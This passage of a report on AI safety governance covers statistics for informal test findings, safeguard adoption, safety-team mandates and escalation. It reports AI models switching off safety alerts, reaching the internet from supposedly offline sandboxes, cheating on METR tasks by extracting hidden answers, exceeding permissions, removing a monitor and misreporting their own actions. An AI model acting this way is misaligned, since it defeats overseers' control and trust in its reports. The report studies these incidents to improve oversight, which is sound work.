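If a planned repeat finds 30 failures in 5,000 runs, the observed rate stays at 0.6% but the interval narrows to about 0.4% to 0.9%. Ten times as many runs make the interval a little over three times narrower because precision grows roughly with the square root of the sample size. The testing team should leave the first 500 runs out of this estimate because those runs prompted the repeat, which makes them more likely than a fresh sample to overstate the failure rate.

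These intervals assume that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the runs are independent. If the engineer had run ten tasks fifty times each, and all three failures came from one task, the sample would be much better evidence about that task than about coding in general. Running the same ten tasks more times would not fix this.

A test with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The last two rows of the table use a rule of thumb that after n runs without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. A model that fails 0.6% of the time would still pass a 500-run test without a failure about one time in twenty. To be equally confident of less than one failure a day at 200,000 tasks a day, the company would need 600,000 runs without a failure.

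Even that would cover only the situations tested. In February 2026 Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before giving staff wide access, the first time it had done this. The review went well, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

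A clean result is stronger evidence if the method has already found a known failure. After Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be offline, Anthropic searched its records for other cases. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. In the invented example, the team repeating the test should first check that its scoring catches the engineer's three original failures.

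### Selective reporting

Suppose an engineer runs 40 independent informal tests on a model with nothing wrong with it, and each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%, and on average there will be two. If the engineer reports only the alarms, the result will look solid to the reader.

Three recorded cases of a model switching off an alert are not false alarms in this sense, because the events happened, but the failure rate calculated from them can still be misleading. If a model fails 0.1% of the time and an engineer runs 40 batches of 500 tasks, there is about a 44% chance that at least one batch will contain three or more failures. An engineer who reports only that batch will overstate the failure rate at least sixfold.

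A company that wants to launch has the opposite temptation, to rerun or redesign a test until it shows no problem, and the same remedies work against both temptations.

1. Log every test, including abandoned ones and those that found nothing. A reader who knows there were 40 can demand stronger evidence from each. One simple correction divides the 5% by 40, so that a single test counts only if its result would occur by chance 0.125% of the time.
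2. Fix the method before running the repeat. The engineer writes down the tasks, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the result that would change the decision. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial before it starts.
3. Let another team repeat the test on fresh tasks. If each false alarm has to survive a second test with the same 5% error rate, the chance of at least one getting through falls from 87% to about 10%. An outside evaluator can also do this.

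The scoring rule can matter more than the sample size. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. If it had chosen its rule after seeing the results, it could have supported very different conclusions about the model.

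Decision-makers also need to settle in advance what they will do if an estimate's interval includes their threshold. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI doubling the speed of its AI research. In November 2026 METR estimated the current speed-up at 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, for a somewhat different internal model. Anthropic nevertheless released Mythos 5.2 on the basis that the speed-up stayed below two. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that such an estimate can't rule out a doubling. He also complained that he didn't know what result would have triggered the threshold for biological weapons. The day after the release, Anthropic said that it had met the research threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Under the checklist, the engineer would have to specify a number before the repeat.

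### Adopting a safeguard nobody asked for

Suppose the engineer in the invented example has also written a filter that blocks commands that switch off safety alerts, and has kept it on their own machine. The company must now decide whether to install it. The first three steps below are normal software practice, although companies often skip them for small tools. The last two are proposals that draw on what AI developers have recently done.

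1. Assign an owner. Someone other than the engineer agrees to maintain the filter and to answer when it breaks. Otherwise it will stop working some time after the engineer changes jobs.
2. Review the code. The team whose system will run the filter reads it, and security staff try to get around it. In October 2026 three US agencies recommended testing and attacking control measures before deploying them, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports.
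3. Measure false alarms and the burden on other staff.
4. Test its removal. The team runs the same tasks with the filter on and off, then checks that somebody gets a warning if it disappears.
5. Decide whether the release case, the company's written argument that the model is safe enough, may rely on it.

False alarms can make a good filter impractical. If the filter catches 90% of the 1,200 daily failures and wrongly blocks 1% of the other tasks, it will raise about 1,080 correct alarms and 1,990 false ones a day. At two minutes per alarm, colleagues would spend about 66 hours a day on the false ones and would soon ask to have the filter removed.

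The burden can be reduced, though. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests in early testing with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company restored the model that had posted results to GitHub. OpenAI says the first version of the new monitor was deliberately conservative and that the company has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. The monitor can pause a session, and the user decides whether to continue.

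OpenAI's method of testing that monitor would also work for the filter. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the monitor running. The monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity. But a model doesn't always misbehave again when a session is replayed, so the absence of misbehaviour may not be due to the safeguard. The engineer should therefore also run the tasks without the filter.

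The warning in the fourth step matters because a missing safeguard is easy to overlook. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, describes Anthropic's disclosure that month that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, indicates the scale. The Astra incident adds the requirement that the test checking for the filter be kept where coding agents can't edit it.

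On the fifth step, a company can treat the filter as an extra precaution that the release case ignores, or it can count on it. Ignoring the filter in the release case needs little evidence, but counting on it needs a lot, because the filter's success rate is itself an estimate. If it caught 27 of the 30 failures in the planned repeat, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%, so roughly 25 to 320 of 1,200 daily failures would get through. A reasonable rule would be to leave the filter out of the release case until it has run for some weeks with an owner, a removal warning and a larger test behind it. OpenAI plans to apply a stricter rule to its own monitoring, requiring a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) for the monitoring of each category of workload and automatically shutting down any workload that falls short.

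### How developers have recorded late and unplanned findings

Developers already report findings that arrive late or from unexpected directions. What happens to the release varies a great deal.

In the Fable 5.1 sandbox case, Anthropic released the model. It rated the incident as low severity because the models had not tried to hide what they did, had altered nothing outside the evaluation, had used no hacking techniques and did not seem to be searching for weaknesses. These reasons are specific enough for a reader to dispute, which makes the entry a good example of how to record an informal finding. The same card discloses that some computer-use training exercises had rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that an audit found around half of all such exercises encouraged or allowed cheating. Anthropic temporarily removed those exercises from future training runs, but released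 the model already trained on them.

Claude Mythos Preview had a narrower release, to only a small number of partners, because of its ability to find and exploit security weaknesses. In the April 2026 system card, Anthropic also admitted that oversights discovered late in its evaluation had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and overestimating how far it could trust the model's written reasoning, but these oversights were not its reason for limiting the release.

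One of the problems with that model was a training error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* explains that in about 8% of training episodes, the system that graded the model could also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good but reveals less. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood thinks checking 100 random samples would probably have caught it. At a rate of 8%, the chance of missing it would be about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

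Findings can also change a risk assessment after release. In August 2026 Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because of the classifier gap, although the rating stayed at "low" or below. It also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that the company attributed the misalignment change to greater uncertainty after the recent cybersecurity incidents, and maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". An informal finding could also raise a risk rating by making decision-makers less certain, even if it doesn't prove that the risk has grown.

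OpenAI went furthest with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September 2026, shortly before a planned October launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model acted beyond its permissions and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company will keep the base model and look for the root cause, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The evidence came from OpenAI's internal testing, so the case shows that behaviour like that in the invented example can stop a launch, but it doesn't show that findings from an unassigned test could do so.

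A system card can also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 opens with a dated list of changes made two days after release, mostly small corrections. A developer could add a late finding to such a list, but by then it could only affect later decisions.

### When findings soften between draft and publication

In the invented example, the release report might change "3 of 500 tasks" to "rare cases", omit the upper end of the interval, or lower the severity rating without any new data. Each edit can look reasonable by itself, and some will be right. If the planned repeat finds a rate of 0.1%, the report should give that rate. Wording that becomes milder while the evidence stays the same is a warning sign.

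Before publishing the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft left out important concerns. Mythos 5's review found the draft accurate but raised concerns about which findings it included. Staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two other observations that the card covered only in aggregate, and the draft omitted an audit result that was within the range of chance. Anthropic replied that it needed permission from outside partners to describe the two observations and considered them less worrying. It published the exchange, which lets readers see what it had left out. The reviewer was the company's own product, so a team of people with the same access would be a stronger check.

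Outside evaluators soften findings as well, and METR is unusually open about it. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, explains that companies could redact their non-public information or leave the project silently. The report omits some supporting detail without noting the omission, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information.

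*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2025) showed the report's redacted passages to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR, asked both whether the redactions were appropriate, and published a review from each with the report. A company could do the same on a small scale for an informal finding. It would keep the engineer's original six-part note, record a reason for every later change to the claim, the numbers or the severity, and let the engineer read the final wording before the release decision. Any objection from the engineer should go to the decision-makers with the report.

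## What safety teams are authorised to do, and who decides on release

Someone must have the authority to act on safety evidence, however well documented it is. A safety team's mandate sets out in writing which models it can test, what resources it has, and whether it can hold up a release or only advise. At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff prepare the evidence and top executives decide on release.

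### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's main rules are in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Anthropic revises its rules more often, and the table uses version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July.

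| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may submit evidence | Staff who run the required evaluations, and outside experts if the Safety Advisory Group wants them. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the rules. | Internal experts who draft the risk reports, and staff who comment on the drafts. Any employee can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they prefer. |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | No standing group; staff comments and sometimes outside reviewers |
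| Who decides | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can block or delay | The board, and its Safety and Security Committee for major releases | The Responsible Scaling Officer, by withholding approval; in one situation, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Internal deployment | Covers major new agents that only staff use, and any model at "Critical" | Covers internal models that pose significantly more risk than those Anthropic has already analysed |

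OpenAI's advisory group can ask for more tests, find that the safeguards fall short and propose conditions for a release. But the leadership can accept whatever risk remains, and it can decide without hearing from the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one year at a time, and its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed.

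OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) stated that the Safety and Security Committee "has the authority to delay a release" until it is satisfied that the company has resolved its safety concerns.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve each risk report. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement, but the chief executive would presumably prevail because the officer is an employee. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to choose some of the board's members, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

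Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced this with narrower promises. For example, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if the company clearly leads its competitors or if all of them have strong safeguards. In other situations it may pause but does not promise to. An employee who shows that a safeguard doesn't work can therefore no longer point to a rule requiring a pause, and has to persuade two people that the risks outweigh the benefits.

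Both companies' rules are weaker for internal deployment. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated "High" for cybersecurity. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the attention to internal use a clear improvement, but argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves open how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's separate legal framework of May 2026 covers internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. A safety review now precedes internal use, but OpenAI writes only that the advisory group "may" review the result.

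Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk than those it has analysed, so staff may already be using the model when the analysis is published. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its process for reviewing models before internal deployment.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers have similar policies on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features these policies share, but notes that each company takes its own approach. The rules described here date from 2025, and the companies may have changed them since California began requiring published frameworks in January 2026.

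Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came closest to giving an internal body a veto. If a model had reached one of the company's critical capability levels, the company could not release it generally until a governance body accepted the safety case. In September 2025 the company extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

Meta promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold and to stop developing one that reached "critical", unless it could reduce the risk. Its framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each major risk, including loss of control over a model. Its measure of loss-of-control risk was a benchmark of how often a model lies.

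### Where the invented finding would enter

Most of these rules address far more serious harm than the hypothetical finding, in which a safety alert was switched off in 3 of 500 coding tasks. OpenAI's framework, for instance, covers risks of killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

At OpenAI, the finding's importance would depend on the model's abilities in the three areas the framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If the model is rated High or Critical in any of them, the finding falls under the category "Undermining Safeguards", and the company has to show that its safeguards are adequate despite the behaviour. The engineer's note would then belong in the safeguards report. If the model is rated lower in all three, the framework requires no response. Staff could still mention the finding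 in the capabilities report, which can include "noteworthy observations" and which the advisory group would read.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so a finding about one imminent release would more likely go into the alignment assessment in the system card, which has included informal staff reports before. If a risk report is being prepared at the time, the engineer can comment on the draft, and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the report. This gives an ordinary employee a more direct route to the decision-makers than anything in OpenAI's framework.

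The channel for reporting breaches would suit the engineer less well, because a misbehaving model does not by itself break the company's policy. It could apply if Anthropic had described the alert as a working safeguard in its last risk report, since the company promises to keep to such descriptions or report changes. An engineer who is unsure can make an informal inquiry about a possible violation, an option Anthropic (2026) added in February.

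At Google DeepMind, under the 2025 rules, the finding would be evidence against the safety case if the model had reached a critical level. At Meta, it would fit neither of the company's two risk areas, so the engineer would have to rely on ordinary product reviews. At xAI, the engineer could go to the risk owner for loss of control, although a benchmark for lying would not have caught the behaviour.

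### Teams that lost their mandate

OpenAI has closed two teams whose names suggested a central role in safety. It set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, under its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research to help meet its safety goals.

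The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of OpenAI's 2023 chip supply. If that supply had grown fivefold, the team's 20% would have been 4% of the new total.

In September 2024, OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team, a handful of people whose purpose was to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026, moved its members to other work and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The company described this as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving business. The team's stated purpose did not include reviewing releases, so its closure is weak evidence about how OpenAI makes release decisions.

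A third case matters more for releases, but the facts are in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks from its models in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. The Preparedness Framework makes the leadership responsible for providing resources but guarantees the team no particular size or budget, so it would not settle the dispute.

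David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the start of October 2026. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, overseen the reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. An employee with a finding nobody had asked for would have wanted to reach someone in this position.

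In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Robinson argued that this makes regular failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. Robinson wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slower planning. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson as saying that OpenAI, rushing from one launch to the next, "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

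OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also pointed to more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. The two accounts can both be true, because a company can stop a launch when tests go badly and still discover too many of its problems after release.

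In the essay, which is one person's view, Robinson thought that the main problem was culture and that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. Robinson had helped to write the rules but had little faith in what rules alone can do, and the essay is not really an argument for giving safety teams more formal power.

### Training and launches that safety concerns delayed in 2026

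Evidence about safety changed plans several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then considered each workload separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

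The written thresholds also had an effect in the same weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for an upcoming model, Astra. It moved Astra to its strictest security requirements, and a significant number of workloads stayed paused until they met those requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed any model at that level. Astra would go to a limited group first, with extra safeguards that an OpenAI vice-president, Amelia Glaese, warned could "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

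According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days after another incident in September. On 28 September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the later model that had done badly on alignment tests, and it released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. The decision was probably easier because the company could cancel one model without stopping the whole product line.

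Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage of development. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has postponed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision precautionary and denied that any incident or specific concern had prompted it. Anthropic is moving dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. Its shares were up 8% at the time, although one day's price is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

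Astra's Critical rating is the best evidence that a mandate matters. OpenAI had written the threshold sixteen months earlier, its own evaluations suggested that the model might meet it, and restrictions followed even though nothing had gone wrong with Astra. The two training pauses followed incidents, so they show that OpenAI reacts to trouble. Anthropic's delay shows that a chief executive can choose caution, and it did not depend on a safety team having a mandate. Neither company has disclosed that any of these cases began with a test an employee ran without being assigned it.

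OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since proposed a further checkpoint, which would make structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the company adopts this as a firm rule, an employee could use a finding to challenge a run months before anyone writes a release report.

### Advice or a veto

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules leave open several questions about a safety team's powers. The most contentious is whether the team should be able to stop a release.

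Having safety teams advise on releases rather than decide them has advantages. One person is clearly accountable for the decision, and that person can weigh things the safety team may know little about, such as what customers would use instead. Advisers can also be blunter when their objections do not automatically stop a launch.

A veto creates problems of its own. A bug in a test could block a sound product. People will blame a veto holder much more for a harmful release than for a needless delay, so the holder will lean towards refusing. Product teams that fear a refusal have a reason to share evidence late or to argue that a model falls outside the rules. If the leadership appoints the veto holders, it can replace them after the first unwelcome refusal. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone also applies to a veto. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers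 with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses some of its ability to do safety research.

The argument for giving safety teams a veto is that companies tend to keep to a launch date even when those teams advise against it. The responsible-AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had this experience. An executive who has promised a product to customers is also badly placed to judge whether three failures in 500 justify breaking the promise.

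A proposed temporary hold would avoid most of the problems on both sides. The safety team could stop a release for ten working days, which should be long enough for another team to repeat the invented test on 5,000 fresh tasks. After that, the chief executive could release the model anyway, but would have to send written reasons to the board's safety committee. If the team had wrongly held one in four of the 12 launches in Robinson's time, OpenAI would have lost only 30 working days, or about 3% of the working days in that period. Launches are more frequent now, so the lost time would be greater, but a mistaken hold would still end automatically.

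### Who the team reports to

A safety team that reports to the head of research hears about new models early and has colleagues who can fix what it finds. OpenAI made a similar argument when it dispersed the Superalignment team. But the same manager sets the team's budget and promotions and also wants to launch the models.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, expects a bank's board or its risk committee to approve the dismissal of the chief risk officer. An AI developer could apply the same rule to the head of its safety team, who would work within research day to day but could also speak to the board's committee without an executive present. Anthropic already has a similar arrangement for reports from staff. At least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer can receive them, and so can a board member if the report concerns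 the officer. The next section covers the steps an employee can take after a refusal.

### Compute, staff time and access to models

Reserved computing power lets a safety team keep working when the company gives priority to other projects, but monitoring can use a lot of it. OpenAI's monitoring overhead is roughly 20% of the inference compute (the processing power used to run models) being monitored. At that rate, a team with 1% of a company's compute could monitor only workloads that use about 5% of the total. With the 0.3% that Rohin Shah thought realistic for ten employees whom the company tolerates, it could monitor about 1.5%.

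The argument against a fixed share is that needs vary, so the reserve might sit mostly idle in a quiet month and run out just before a launch. Companies can also meet a percentage by relabelling ordinary work as safety work. A better rule might combine a small guaranteed reserve with priority for tests on any model close to release. OpenAI did something similar in August when it moved safety and alignment workloads to its new secure environments before moving others.

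Staff time needs the same protection. A mandate could let any technical employee spend a few days on an unassigned safety test if they register it first. Managers would lose some of their staff's time, but the company would find out what people are testing.

The right to test any model is harder to grant because it conflicts with security. OpenAI limits access to its most capable models to people who need it, with good reason, since the Hugging Face break-in began with an evaluation. But a safety team still needs access to models that the company has no plans to sell, because staff may use them for months. The right could therefore cover every model, provided all tests run in an approved, monitored environment.

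Without such a right, an engineer who tests a model privately is increasingly likely to look like a threat. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search them for, among other things, concerning behaviour by human insiders. That search could well turn up an unassigned evaluation. If the mandate allowed the test and the engineer had registered it, security staff could clear it in minutes.

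### A duty to accept outside findings

The most useful clause for covert safety work would require the safety team to accept findings from people outside it. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy contains such a clause. Anthropic comes closer by promising to investigate every report promptly, document the outcome and update the board each quarter. But the promise covers only breaches of its policy, and the engineer in the invented example wants to report a fault in a model.

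The main objection to making a safety team investigate every finding is volume. At a company with thousands of employees, the team could spend all its time on half-finished tests and investigate nothing well. The team should instead have to read any finding that comes with the six-part checklist from the previous section, reply in writing before the release decision, and attach unresolved findings to the report that goes to the advisory group. It could still conclude that a finding is wrong or trivial. In the invented example, the engineer would have to do some work to meet the standard, but the team could not ignore the note.

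### Signs that a mandate exists only on paper

A first warning sign is that safety advice never changes a release. A company can check this by recording, for each of its last ten releases, whether the advisers' recommendation changed the date, the safeguards or who got access. If none changed, staff may have fixed every problem early. The result is more worrying if the recommendations also tended to arrive after the company had announced the launch.

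In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and that development should halt until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. Astra received a Critical rating before OpenAI had finished the update. OpenAI paused much of the work and imposed stricter controls, but outsiders could not check these measures against a Critical standard because OpenAI had not published one in advance.

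Rules that change as a model approaches them also deserve scrutiny. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, however much AI was contributing. It published the change and its reasons, and it still declared the threshold met in November, so this revision did not let the company avoid the rule. A revision without a public explanation would be much more suspicious.

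Budgets and staffing are harder for a company to misrepresent than policies. Employees can compare the compute a safety team requested with what it received, and check whether the people named in the framework are still in their jobs. They can also test the team's mandate directly by sending it a small, well-documented finding and a specific request some weeks before a launch, then seeing whether anyone answers before the model is released.

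## Escalating a safety concern inside the company

Escalation means taking a concern to someone with more authority when the first person to hear it does not resolve it. In the invented example, the engineer would need to escalate if the staff preparing the release reports replied that three failures in 500 were too few to act on. AI developers have internal channels for reporting problems, but none appears to have published a procedure that covers whom an employee should approach next, how long to wait for an answer, and whether the launch will be held in the meantime.

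### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

Two OpenAI employees reached the company's top executives without such a path, and little came of it. They sent emails months before the Hugging Face incident because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a September 2026 New York Times story reprinted by the Indian news site DT Next. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. They also said that staff had raised such concerns for months, and that the company had brushed them aside or acted too slowly.

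OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. Pusateri acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development.

The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages. Better monitoring might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI staff received an alert in June and the attack still went ahead. The executives' reply still matters, because it addressed the schedule and not whether the monitoring was good enough. An escalation path should require someone to answer that question.

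### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has two formal processes for staff who disagree with it. One, the Differing Professional Opinion programme, covers positions the agency has already adopted. An NRC directive (2023) sets out the steps.

1. The employee discusses the disagreement informally with managers, unless special circumstances prevent it.
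2. The employee submits a form describing the disputed position, their own view, its safety significance, the consequences of ignoring it and some alternatives. They can also suggest members for a review panel.
3. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days and may spend another 10 trying to settle the matter informally.
4. The agency sets up a panel within 10 business days. It normally has three members, including one from the employee's list. The chair cannot be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's boss.
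5. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with the employee and reports within 75 business days.
6. A senior manager decides within 30 business days and explains the decision in writing. The panel's advice is not binding.
7. The employee has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's most senior staff official. The target for an answer is 77 business days.

Without an appeal, these targets add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks. During David Robinson's time at OpenAI, the company launched a frontier model about every 15 weeks. At that pace, a ruling would arrive after the disputed launch and probably after the next one. The directive does tell senior managers to act sooner on an immediate danger to the public.

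The other process, called non-concurrence, covers documents still in draft and is a much better model for a pending release. Under NRC (2020) rules, an employee who will not approve a draft explains why on a form and proposes alternatives, normally within five business days of announcing the objection. The employee's supervisor adds comments. A manager senior to the document's signer oversees the review, and everyone on the approval list receives the form and may withdraw their own approval. The signer normally waits until the review is complete and must consult the head of the enforcement office before signing earlier. Managers should not hold the objector responsible for the delay.

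Only people who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document have a right to use this process. Others can ask to use it if they have specific information that would improve the decision. An engineer with a result from a test no one assigned is in this position, so an AI developer should give people with such information a right to use the process too.

Both processes have been slow. Non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), and the agency has not always met its 135-day goal for differing opinions. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (October 2025) recommended quicker handling and more ways to settle disputes without escalation. In March 2026 the NRC announced new targets of 11 to 15 business days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for differing opinions. It now ranks each case by safety significance,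 checks whether it has already dealt with the issue, and frees reviewers from other work until they finish. Two pilot cases took an average of 7.5 business days, but two cases are too few to show whether faster reviews catch as many problems. The pressure for reform came partly from a law and an executive order meant to speed up licensing.

### NASA's formal dissent

Like AI developers, NASA works towards launch dates, and its rules state what happens to the work while a dispute continues. The agency has good reason for such rules, as NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges mishaps in which technically sound objections never reached the decision-makers.

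Under NASA's rules for space flight projects, a team member who disagrees with a decision can either support it fully or raise a formal dissent. If there is time, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. This account goes to the next level of management, and the level above is notified. In urgent cases, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards. The dissenter receives management's decision in writing, and it becomes part of the project's record. The dissenter can appeal level by level up to the head of NASA. The rules call for speed but set no deadlines in days.

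Where possible, NASA wants disputes settled before anyone acts on the disputed decision. Otherwise, the project manager may "proceed at risk" while the dispute continues, provided the next level of management knows.

Dissenters also get help from technical authorities, who are senior engineering, safety and medical staff funded independently of the project. NASA created the role after investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended an independent engineering authority. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) says these staff should look for people who disagree, try to settle the matter within the project, and guide the dissenter through the process if that fails.

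The same presentation describes a weakness called "churn". It most often occurs when a project accepts a technical risk and some staff still strongly disagree, but nobody files a dissent, so the issue keeps causing distraction. It also occurs when people delay decisions by threatening to file, or when a dissenter keeps fighting after a final ruling.

### How often objections change anything

Staff rarely use the formal processes. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing opinions in about ten years, and it now handles about ten or fewer cases a year across both programmes. These low numbers could mean that informal discussion works well or that people are afraid.

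There is little evidence that objections change decisions. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels at US agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found few public success stories. The report distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of a disagreement from channels that investigate it and reach a conclusion. An AI developer needs the second kind, because it has to either approve a release or not.

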